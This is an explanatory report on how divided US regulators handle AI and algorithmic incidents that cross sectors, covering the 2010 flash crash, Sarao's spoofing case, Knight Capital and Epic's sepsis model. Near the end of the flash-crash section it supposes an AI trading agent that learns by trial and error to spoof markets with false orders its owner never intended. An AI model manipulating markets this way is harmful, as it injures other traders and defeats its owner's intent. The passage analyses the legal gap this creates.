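# How divided US regulators handle AI incidents that cross sectors

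## How US agencies divide responsibility for AI

The United States has no single agency for artificial intelligence (AI) and relies on agencies that Congress created for other purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical products. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversee financial markets, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees telephone and broadcast services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices business conduct across most of the rest of the economy. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce state law. When an AI system causes harm, an authority can respond only if its statutes cover the product, the company or the conduct, so several authorities may be able to respond, or none.

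### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, use the legal term "organic statute" for the law that grants an agency its authority and sets its jurisdiction. An agency's jurisdiction is the people, products and conduct it has power over. The agency cannot act outside its jurisdiction, however serious the harm.

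Inside its jurisdiction, an agency can usually write binding rules, decide individual cases, investigate companies and punish violations. For AI, the power to investigate may matter most, because companies generally treat how they trained and tested a system as a trade secret. An agency with subpoena power can demand that information. Sharma and Rozenshtein point out that without subpoena power, the government depends on outside sources such as whistleblowers, who risk their careers. Some federal bodies that are prominent in AI policy have no subpoena power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, publishes voluntary technical standards.

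Courts decide where an agency's jurisdiction ends. For four decades they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. According to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, judges now interpret the statute themselves unless Congress expressly left the interpretation to the agency. The institute cited the FDA's decision to treat tests that laboratories develop in-house as medical "devices" as a vulnerable reading, and a federal court in Texas threw out that rule in March 2025. An agency that applies an old definition to a new kind of AI system also risks having a court reject its reading.

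### What each statute covers

An AI system comes under an agency only if it fits that agency's definition below. Each definition describes something other than AI, and none contains the words "artificial intelligence".

The FDA regulates AI software that meets the legal definition of a "device". The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, a section of the food and drug law, lists instruments, machines and similar articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. Articles intended to affect the structure or any function of the body also count, so long as they do not work mainly through chemical action, as drugs do. Whether software qualifies depends largely on its intended use. If a company sells one program to detect skin cancer and another with the same image-recognition code to sort holiday photographs, only the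 first is a device. A general-purpose chatbot that answers medical questions is harder to classify, since its maker may never have offered it for diagnosis. Congress has also exempted certain software functions, including some that support doctors' decisions.

Unlike most agencies that deal with AI, the FDA can keep many products off the market until it has reviewed them. Agencies without this power usually act after the harm has occurred. The AI Now Institute calls the FDA's control over market entry critical to the agency's effectiveness and describes comparable controls for AI in general as haphazard.

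The SEC and the CFTC divide financial markets by type of contract. The SEC regulates securities, which its statutes define in a long list that includes stocks, bonds and "investment contracts". The CFTC regulates most derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The Commodity Exchange Act, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps, in which two parties exchange payments tied to a price or rate, and over "contracts of sale of a commodity for future delivery", or futures. The law makes exceptions in the SEC's favor. The official text on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site, preserves the SEC's authority over certain options while giving the CFTC futures on an index of securities. The SEC therefore oversees trading in a company's shares, and the CFTC oversees futures on an index that contains them, although the two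 prices move together. Because neither agency's definition depends on whether a person or a machine placed the order, a program that trades both the shares and the futures within a second comes under both agencies.

The FCC's most relevant power covers calls that use artificial voices. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, which dates from 1991, prohibits calls to mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior express consent of the person called. A similar ban covers home lines, though the FCC may exempt noncommercial calls to them. Emergency calls are exempt. The ban applies to "any person", including callers outside the telephone business. It mostly applies regardless of what the message says, so a truthful recording can violate it. It does not cover someone who dials by hand and lies in their own voice. Congress did not define "artificial",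 so the FCC and the courts must decide what the word covers.

The FDA, SEC, CFTC and FCC are sector regulators, each responsible for one industry or type of product. The FTC is a general enforcer, with authority over most businesses. Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", but it excludes banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, airlines, and common carriers such as telephone companies from the FTC's authority. It also largely excludes meatpackers and stockyards. Most of these industries have their own regulators.

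The exclusions can divide responsibility for a single AI product between regulators. Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes customers the wrong interest rate. The FTC cannot act against the bank, which banking regulators oversee, but it can act against the software company that sold the chatbot if that company lied about the chatbot's accuracy. The software company is the developer, the company that builds an AI model or system. The bank is the deployer, the company or person that puts the system to use.

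### Unfair practices and deceptive practices

"Unfair" and "deceptive" are separate grounds, and the FTC needs only one of them. Congress wrote the test for unfairness into Section 5 in 1994. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if three things are true:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

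The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its decision. The agency cannot ban a use of AI as unfair merely because the use offends a widely held principle, but has to point to an injury.

The FTC's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid illustrates the test. According to the complaint, announced in December 2023, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees who trusted the alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them out, or called the police, sometimes in front of the customers' families. False alerts were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never tested the technology's accuracy, before or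 after installing it, and that its failures caused "substantial injury". Shoppers could hardly avoid a system that the company did not tell them about. Preventing theft is a legitimate benefit, but it does little to justify using a system whose error rate the company never measured.

Deception has a different test, which the statute does not spell out, so lawyers rely on a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to a congressional committee. The statement sets out three elements. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges it from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances or, if the seller targets a specific group such as children or the terminally ill, a reasonable member of that group. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do.

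Under the 1983 statement, the FTC does not have to show that anyone was fooled. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. A disclaimer may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. Selling a product also implies that it is fit for the purpose for which it is sold, so a developer that sells an AI system for a job it is not fit to do can mislead buyers without making an explicit false statement.

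The FTC's settlement with Cox Media Group involved false claims about AI. Cox and two smaller marketing firms sold a service called "Active Listening". They told small businesses that it used AI to pick up conversations near smart devices in real time and target local ads based on them, and that the people overheard had opted in. According to the complaints the FTC announced in May 2026, the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a significant markup. The service used no voice data, and nobody had opted in. Small businesses had no easy way to check the claims, which were the reason to buy the service. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without adequate consent would itself have violated Section 5.

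These tests are hard to apply to unintended model errors. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which a company that distorts its AI system's outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes may be deceiving consumers. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) notes that, by contrast, "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models produce because of technical limits, do not by themselves raise Section 5 concerns under the proposal. If the FTC keeps that position, it will be able to act on an incident that begins with a model error only if there is a further problem, such as an exaggerated claim of accuracy or a failure to test like the one alleged against Rite Aid.

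The FTC's remedies are also limited. The basic remedy in Section 5 is an order to stop. Civil penalties mostly come later, when a company violates a final order or knowingly breaks an FTC rule, so a company with no earlier order against it often faces no civil penalty for a first violation. The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments had raised to $53,088 by the time of the Cox settlement.

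### State attorneys general and private suits

State attorneys general are also general enforcers. Every state has a consumer protection statute, and most resemble Section 5 in banning unfair or deceptive practices. Attorneys general can usually demand documents, seek court orders and recover money for residents. Many can also seek civil penalties for a first violation, which the FTC generally cannot. The conduct must be connected to their state, and some state laws exempt industries that another regulator already supervises. But attorneys general can bring a case without waiting for a federal agency to decide that it has jurisdiction.

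The federal government has begun to contest part of this role. In its proposed policy statement, the FTC asserts that federal law impliedly preempts (overrides) state AI laws, such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, where they conflict with Section 5. Groups that seldom agree objected to the proposal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026) and the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future argued that Section 5 gives the FTC no power to displace state AI laws that Congress has left standing. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center with a free-market outlook, wrote that established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act". The objectors have the stronger argument, because a policy statement announces how an agency reads the law, and after *Loper Bright* no court has to adopt that reading. The dispute also concerns state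 laws written for AI, so it leaves ordinary state bans on deception largely untouched.

The remaining route is a private lawsuit, which the FTC Act does not allow but some other statutes do. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a person who receives an illegal artificial-voice call can claim actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a judge can triple the award if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. The FCC can impose its own penalties for the same calls. Where no statute allows a suit, people rely on older law on negligence, product liability and breach of contract.

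Private lawsuits are important where regulators have no clear power, because a plaintiff does not have to fit the case into any agency's jurisdiction. However, Sharma and Rozenshtein explain that a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, while an agency can act on a risk or on harm spread thinly over many people. Online services may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from liability for what other people post. The AI Now Institute reports that some legal scholars expect Section 230 not to cover chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these systems create content rather than just passing it on.

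### Gaps and overlaps

Because there are so many separate definitions, some conduct will meet several of them and some will meet none. A gap is harmful conduct that no agency has clear power to investigate or stop. Sharma and Rozenshtein attribute gaps to the statutes that created the agencies. In their example, the FCC might have authority over AI in telecommunications but not in health care or finance, so a technology used in all three can lack a clear regulator.

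The word "clear" matters in that definition because an agency can have power over an incident without being sure of it. For example, a free general-purpose chatbot, offered with honest warnings and no medical claims, might persuade a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The FDA would have to show that the maker intended a medical use. The FTC would struggle to find a misleading claim. It could argue that the product was unfair, but the company would answer that the user had read the warnings and could have avoided the injury. An agency might still win such a case, but none could be confident of its power when deciding whether to spend money on an investigation.

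A gap in legal authority is also different from inaction. Agencies with ample authority may lack staff, or their leaders may have other priorities. Sharma and Rozenshtein list both problems and add that AI companies can outbid the government for experts. The result looks the same to a victim, but Congress can close a gap only by changing a statute, while an agency that does not use its power needs money or different leadership.

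Agencies' responsibilities overlap when two or more of them have power to act on the same conduct. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice in automated calls to sell shares in a company that does not exist, the FCC can act on the artificial voice, the SEC on the fake shares and the FTC on the deception. The attorney general of every state where people received the calls can also act. Overlap gives victims more than one chance of getting help. But agencies may also demand the same documents separately, or leave a case waiting for a long time because each assumes that another has taken it.

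### How agencies work together

Congress sometimes settles overlaps between agencies in advance. In 1992 it split responsibility for pay-per-call telephone services, where the caller pays for the content of the call. According to the text on GovInfo, the FCC makes rules for the telephone carriers and the FTC makes rules for the businesses that sell the services. The carriers must also require those businesses, by contract or tariff, to obey the FTC's rules. No comparable division exists for AI in general, so the agencies mostly use the tools they already have.

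The simplest tool is a referral, in which one agency passes a case to another with the power to act. Some referrals follow from statute. For instance, when a company violates a final FTC order, Section 5 provides for the US Attorney General to sue for penalties.

Agencies that often deal with each other may sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on sharing information and dividing work. The FTC and the FCC signed one on consumer protection in 2015. These agreements can settle which agency takes the lead and how staff exchange complaints, but they do not change either agency's legal powers.

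In a joint investigation, two or more authorities gather evidence together. To do this, they must be allowed to share confidential information, which the AI Now Institute lists as a power that a new AI agency might need. The authorities may then go to court together. Newsroom America reported that the FTC and 22 states filed a single lawsuit in August 2026 accusing Amazon of secretly inflating prices in its advertising auctions. The case was not about AI, but the same method could also be used in AI cases.

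Agencies can also write a joint rule, which each adopts under its own statute. The SEC and the CFTC did so in 2012, when they defined which swaps each agency regulates. Joint rules are slow to write because each agency has to approve the same text, but unlike a memorandum, they bind companies.

All four tools address overlaps in agencies' authority but do much less about gaps, because two agencies that both lack power over some conduct do not gain it by signing an agreement. At most, they may discover by sharing information that one of them already had that power.

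### Four questions for any incident

Responsibility depends on the facts of each case, so the same four questions are useful for a stock market crash, a misleading phone call or a faulty medical program.

US agencies differ in when and from whom they first learn of an incident. Sector regulators often have a formal reporting channel. Medical device manufacturers, for example, must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices to the FDA. Agencies that enforce general laws across sectors depend more on complaints, journalists and whistleblowers, and may hear of an incident long after it began.

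The authorities that could investigate an incident include every one with the power to demand evidence, even those that chose not to. Listing them shows whether no agency had that power or whether an agency had it and did not use it.

The legal ground is the statute or rule under which an authority or court acts. It can have little to do with what alarmed people about the incident, as when a case about a deceptive message depends on the kind of voice that delivered it.

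Orders that the FTC (2026) finalized in August required Cox Media Group and its partners to pay $930,000 to compensate customers. The Rite Aid settlement mainly required the company to change its conduct. It barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. In other incidents, the person who was harmed bears the loss.

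## The 2010 flash crash and the two market regulators

On May 6, 2010, US share and futures prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The computer program at the center of this "flash crash" was ordinary trading code that followed a fixed formula and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the present sense. According to the CFTC, a client using such a program chose an algorithm on a trading firm's screen, set a few limits, such as the largest share of market volume to take up, and clicked "OK". The program then placed the orders by itself.

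The crash is still relevant to AI because the harm did not depend on how sophisticated the software was. A person set a goal, and the program carried it out by placing orders that nobody approved individually, faster than anyone could follow. The effects also spread from the futures markets regulated by the CFTC to the stock markets regulated by the SEC. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compared modern markets to a nuclear power plant because both have parts that interact in complicated ways, and a failure in one part quickly affects the others.

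### What happened on May 6

SEC and CFTC staff reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) included an edited version of its summary. Markets were already falling amid worry about European debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average had lost about 2.5%. E-Minis, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Standing orders to buy them had also shrunk, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

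At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale on this scale within the past year, but partly by hand and with algorithms that also used price and time. That sale took more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

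High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within moments, probably bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding more than a few thousand at once, and at 2:41 they began selling heavily too. The E-Mini lost about 3% in four minutes. With few other buyers left, these firms traded the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. Standing orders to buy fell to about $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

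Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from E-Minis, in the CFTC's market, to shares, in the SEC's. E-Minis should rise and fall with SPY, a heavily traded fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. When E-Minis became cheap, arbitrageurs bought them and simultaneously sold SPY or the shares themselves, which is ordinary arbitrage. SPY lost more than 6% in four and a half minutes.

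At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers came back, and the price soon began to rise. The fund company's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, so more than half of its order went through after the worst of the fall.

Many individual shares kept falling while the futures recovered. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop after a sudden price move. Their staff then had to judge whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, and a significant number of firms withdrew altogether. Falling prices also triggered customers' stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once a share drops to a chosen price. Some orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", token prices that firms set far from the market price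 to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348.

After the market closed, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers, agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, many of them from small investors. Someone who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price was therefore left with the loss, while someone who had sold at 61% below got the shares back. Many trading firms later told the two regulators' staffs that they were unhappy with the cutoff and with how opaquely it had been chosen.

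### How rising volume sped up the selling

A volume target makes sense if heavy trading means many willing buyers. The program then sells quickly when the market can absorb the sales and slowly when it cannot. The figures below show the 9% rule at three invented levels of trading.

| Contracts the market trades per minute | Contracts the program sells per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
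| 10,000 | 900 | 83 minutes |
| 20,000 | 1,800 | 42 minutes |
| 40,000 | 3,600 | 21 minutes |

The actual sale took about as long as the time shown in the bottom row. But on May 6 volume could rise without any new demand. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency traders buy those 900 and pass each one among themselves ten times, which adds 9,000 to the count. If all other trading stays at 10,000, total volume is now 19,000, and the program sells 1,710 contracts in the following minute. The program has nearly doubled its pace, although long-term investors don't want any more contracts than before. The high-frequency traders then have more contracts to pass around, and volume rises again.

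A minimum price would have interrupted this loop, because the program would have stopped selling once the E-Mini fell below it. The staffs concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price moves in stressed conditions, especially when the algorithm does not take price into account. The program worked as its user had set it up, and a CFTC staff member told reporters only that the company had chosen an "unfortunate" time.

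### How two agencies produced one account

Anyone watching prices could see the crash, so neither agency needed a company to report it. The SEC (2010) and the CFTC announced the same day that they were reviewing it and would publish their findings.

The CFTC and SEC already had a shared advisory committee, one of 20 recommendations in their 2009 joint report on harmonizing their rules. According to the agencies' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the crash became the first item on that committee's agenda. The two staffs issued these preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final report to September 30, less than five months after the crash.

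The regulators' staffs had more trouble with data than with jurisdiction. Trades took microseconds, but the process for collecting trading records was "neither standardized nor fully automated". Between 2 and 3 p.m. alone, about 250 firms had handled E-Mini trades for thousands of accounts. The CFTC's staff began with the accounts that held the ten largest positions on each side. When the preliminary findings came out, the staffs had seen no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism but could not completely rule them out. They later confirmed, through extensive interviews with the trading firms, how selling had moved between futures and shares.

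The Commodity Exchange Act generally bars the CFTC from disclosing information about individual traders, and the final report did not name the fund company. Press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) took the report to mean there was "no one culprit". Nervous markets, vanishing buyers, one very large order and the links between markets had all contributed.

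### What changed in each market

Most of the early fixes came in the share market, where nothing had stopped a single company's stock from falling to a penny. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers, which would automatically pause trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In September it extended the trial to about a thousand companies and some funds. It also approved clearer standards for cancelling trades, because uncertainty about cancellations had made firms reluctant to trade during the crash.

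The new pauses applied across all US share markets, whereas exchanges had acted separately on May 6. The New York Stock Exchange already slowed trading in a share whose price moved sharply, but other exchanges kept trading it. According to the preliminary findings, some people thought the slowdown had sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to return.

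Futures trading rules needed fewer changes because the CME's five-second pause had worked. The staffs cited the pause as evidence that a halt gives people time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. None of the older circuit breakers, which covered both shares and futures, had triggered on May 6, and the two staffs began to consider new settings for them. The joint committee published its own recommendations in February 2011.

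### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC sued Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' home in London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. A large false order to sell makes other traders expect a fall, so they lower their prices. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the false order.

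The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how Sarao automated this. One program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that other traders could see them but seldom trade with them. On May 6 it ran continuously for more than two hours. Its orders, worth $170 million to over $200 million, made up 20–29% of all standing orders to sell. By the end they almost equaled all the standing orders to buy.

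The court found that Sarao had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, which the agencies had linked to the crash in 2010. Sarao admitted the findings to settle the case, so no trial tested them.

The main problem with blaming Sarao is timing. He switched the program off at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steepest fall began, but kept placing other spoof orders until 2:45. Eric Aldrich, Gregory Laughlin and former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest studied the day's trading millisecond by millisecond. They concluded, according to Fortune (2016), that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it. They also supported the 2010 staff report and built a simulation in which a market becomes unstable as the number of buyers falls, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of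 2010*.

The court and the three academics disagree less than it may seem, because the court found that Sarao contributed to the imbalance, not that he alone caused it. Two hours of false selling pressure could have discouraged buyers before the much larger, genuine order arrived. But Sarao turned on the same program 3,653 times over about five years, and the flash crash happened only once. Even though he ran the program for unusually long on May 6, it seems that his spoofing weakened the market that day and the fund company's order was the more immediate trigger.

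The explicit ban on spoofing in futures took effect in July 2011, more than a year after the crash, so the court applied older provisions against price manipulation to Sarao's conduct on May 6. It found that he had intended to move prices and had succeeded. His emails helped establish the intent, including one in which he told a programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down.

The court ordered Sarao to pay the CFTC his $12.9 million in gains and a penalty of twice that amount, and it banned him from trading futures in the United States. It set up no fund for people who had sold at the bottom on May 6. Sarao also pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in a criminal case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and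 prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them with other spoofing cases.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Responsibility was much simpler when software failed at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a routine update in late July 2012. A technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges missed one, and nobody checked the work.

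The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and never retested the old function. The 2012 update reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When customers' orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server on August 1, the old function began filling them but could no longer detect when an order was complete and stop.

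Knight had received 212 small orders, but in 45 minutes its system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The company was left with billions of dollars in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Knight's faulty orders were all for shares, so the SEC could handle the case alone, and it already had a suitable rule. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, it had adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires these brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. They must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them.

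Under this rule the missing controls were themselves the violation, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight meant to disrupt the market or work out how much of each price change Knight had caused. For example, Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those going in. Knight settled in October 2013, less than 15 months after the failure, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. The settlement, which also covered breaches of short-selling rules, required a $12 million penalty and a review by an outside consultant.

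The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Knight bore most of the direct cost of its own mistake, though other traders traded at better or worse prices as a result. The risk of such a loss gave brokers a strong reason to test their code even without the rule. The fund company in 2010 had less reason for caution, because its program's effects fell largely on other people.

The market access rule would probably not have prevented the flash crash. The order that set it off was for futures, and it was not an error. The customer's instruction was itself dangerous, and a control that compares orders with instructions cannot catch that.

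### The CFTC's abandoned rule on automated trading

In 2015 the CFTC tried to regulate automated futures trading more directly. Its proposed Regulation Automated Trading would have required more firms that trade by algorithm to register with the agency, test their software and limit the orders it could send. Sarao had never registered with the CFTC, even though he was among the largest E-Mini traders on some days.

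The most contested part would have required firms to keep the source code of their trading algorithms available to the CFTC without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets and that a government database could leak it. In 2016 the CFTC revised the plan so that the commissioners would have to approve a demand for code, but the opposition continued. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted principles that direct exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.

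This approach relies on the organizations that can stop trading fastest, as the CME did in 2010, but it gives the CFTC less advance knowledge of what the traders' programs do. The agency can still demand the code in an investigation, though usually after the disruption has happened.

### The 2026 memorandum

On March 11, 2026, the chairmen of the SEC and CFTC signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on working together, which replaces a July 2018 memorandum on coordination and information sharing. Several of its provisions would have been useful in 2010. The agencies agree to share data on a specific incident on request, to warn each other of events that could affect both, and to work toward compatible data standards. They also plan to identify possible overlaps at the start of an investigation and to discuss charges, penalties and timing before they file parallel cases.

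Like other memoranda of understanding, this one does not change either agency's legal powers. It creates no binding obligations, and either agency can end it on 30 days' notice. It promises data sharing, but another clause leaves all such sharing to each agency's "sole discretion". The law firm Foley & Lardner expects the memorandum's effect to depend on the rules and guidance that follow.

The agencies' leaders are at least as concerned with sparing firms duplicate regulation as with finding gaps. Foley & Lardner quote SEC Chairman Paul Atkins as saying that the era of "duplicative enforcement actions" is over. A firm whose software disrupts both markets may therefore face one coordinated case instead of two. That would save time and avoid conflicting orders, but it could also leave no backup if the lead agency has the weaker legal grounds or loses interest.

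The memorandum favors "technology-neutral" regulation and refers to "automated systems" that blur the line between the agencies' markets, but it does not mention artificial intelligence. An AI trading agent, which would choose its own trades in pursuit of a goal, therefore comes under the same rules as older software. The market access rule is easy to apply to such an agent because a broker needs adequate controls whether a fixed formula or an AI model generates the orders.

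Spoofing is harder to prove, because the law defines it by the intent to cancel orders. Sarao had explained his intent to his programmers in writing. But an AI agent told only to make money might discover by trial and error that false orders are profitable, and its owner might never have written about such orders or even wanted them. The CFTC could instead use its broader rule against fraud in futures trading, which also covers reckless conduct. It would have to show that the owner disregarded the danger, for instance by ignoring a pattern of large orders that the agent almost always cancelled.

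## The Epic sepsis model and the limits of medical device law

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. About one in three people who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors often miss them. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of US patients, offers hospitals a program called the Epic Sepsis Model that searches those records for people at risk. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes and can alert a nurse or doctor when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

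A failed sepsis alert is much harder to notice than the flash crash was, because a patient the software misses looks like any other patient whose sepsis the staff recognized late. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone outside Epic published a test of it.

### How the model reached hospitals

Epic released the model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model uses penalized logistic regression, which gives each item in the record a weight and converts the weighted total into a risk of sepsis. A penalty on large weights makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

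Epic counted cases in those old records as sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to find sepsis that doctors had already found, at about the time they found it.

Hospitals that already used Epic's records software could use its sepsis model without connecting a separate product. Epic also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to an investigation by the news site STAT cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. By 2021, the sepsis model had 170 customers, which ran hundreds of hospitals.

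No FDA reviewer examined Epic's choices before hospitals switched the model on. A 2016 law had excluded some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device. The FDA took until 2022 to issue final guidance on which software the law excluded.

### What the Michigan study measured

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, which had a license for the model. Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate, but nobody had independently checked. In June 2021, Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an evaluation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

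The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. They defined sepsis using clinical criteria as well as diagnosis codes, and compared those cases with the scores the model had produced.

Their main measure was discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients by risk. The "area under the curve" (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own documents and earlier work with its customers had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

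The other measures depend on the threshold. Michigan Medicine used a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged, was 33% (843 of 2,552). The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Flagging that many stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, not much less than the model did.

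Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model did not flag, was 83%. Because so few patients had sepsis, only 12% of alerts were correct (the positive predictive value), and staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they instead rechecked patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 checks to find each case. Staff who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

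A patient without an alert had a 95% chance of not having sepsis (the negative predictive value), but 93% of all patients did not have sepsis, so a doctor learned very little from the absence of an alert.

Alerts are most useful for patients whom doctors have not yet treated. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, and about 40% of them, nearly 700 people, also went without timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged roughly a fifth of the patients whom doctors were slow to treat. Some press reports mistakenly gave this share as 7%.

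### Epic's reply and later studies

Epic argued that a threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while attending doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold to reduce false alarms. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also used the figure of 183 to defend the model, saying that in real-time use it would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

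The threshold accounts for some of the false alarms. But a higher one would have missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. The definition of sepsis probably explains more of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

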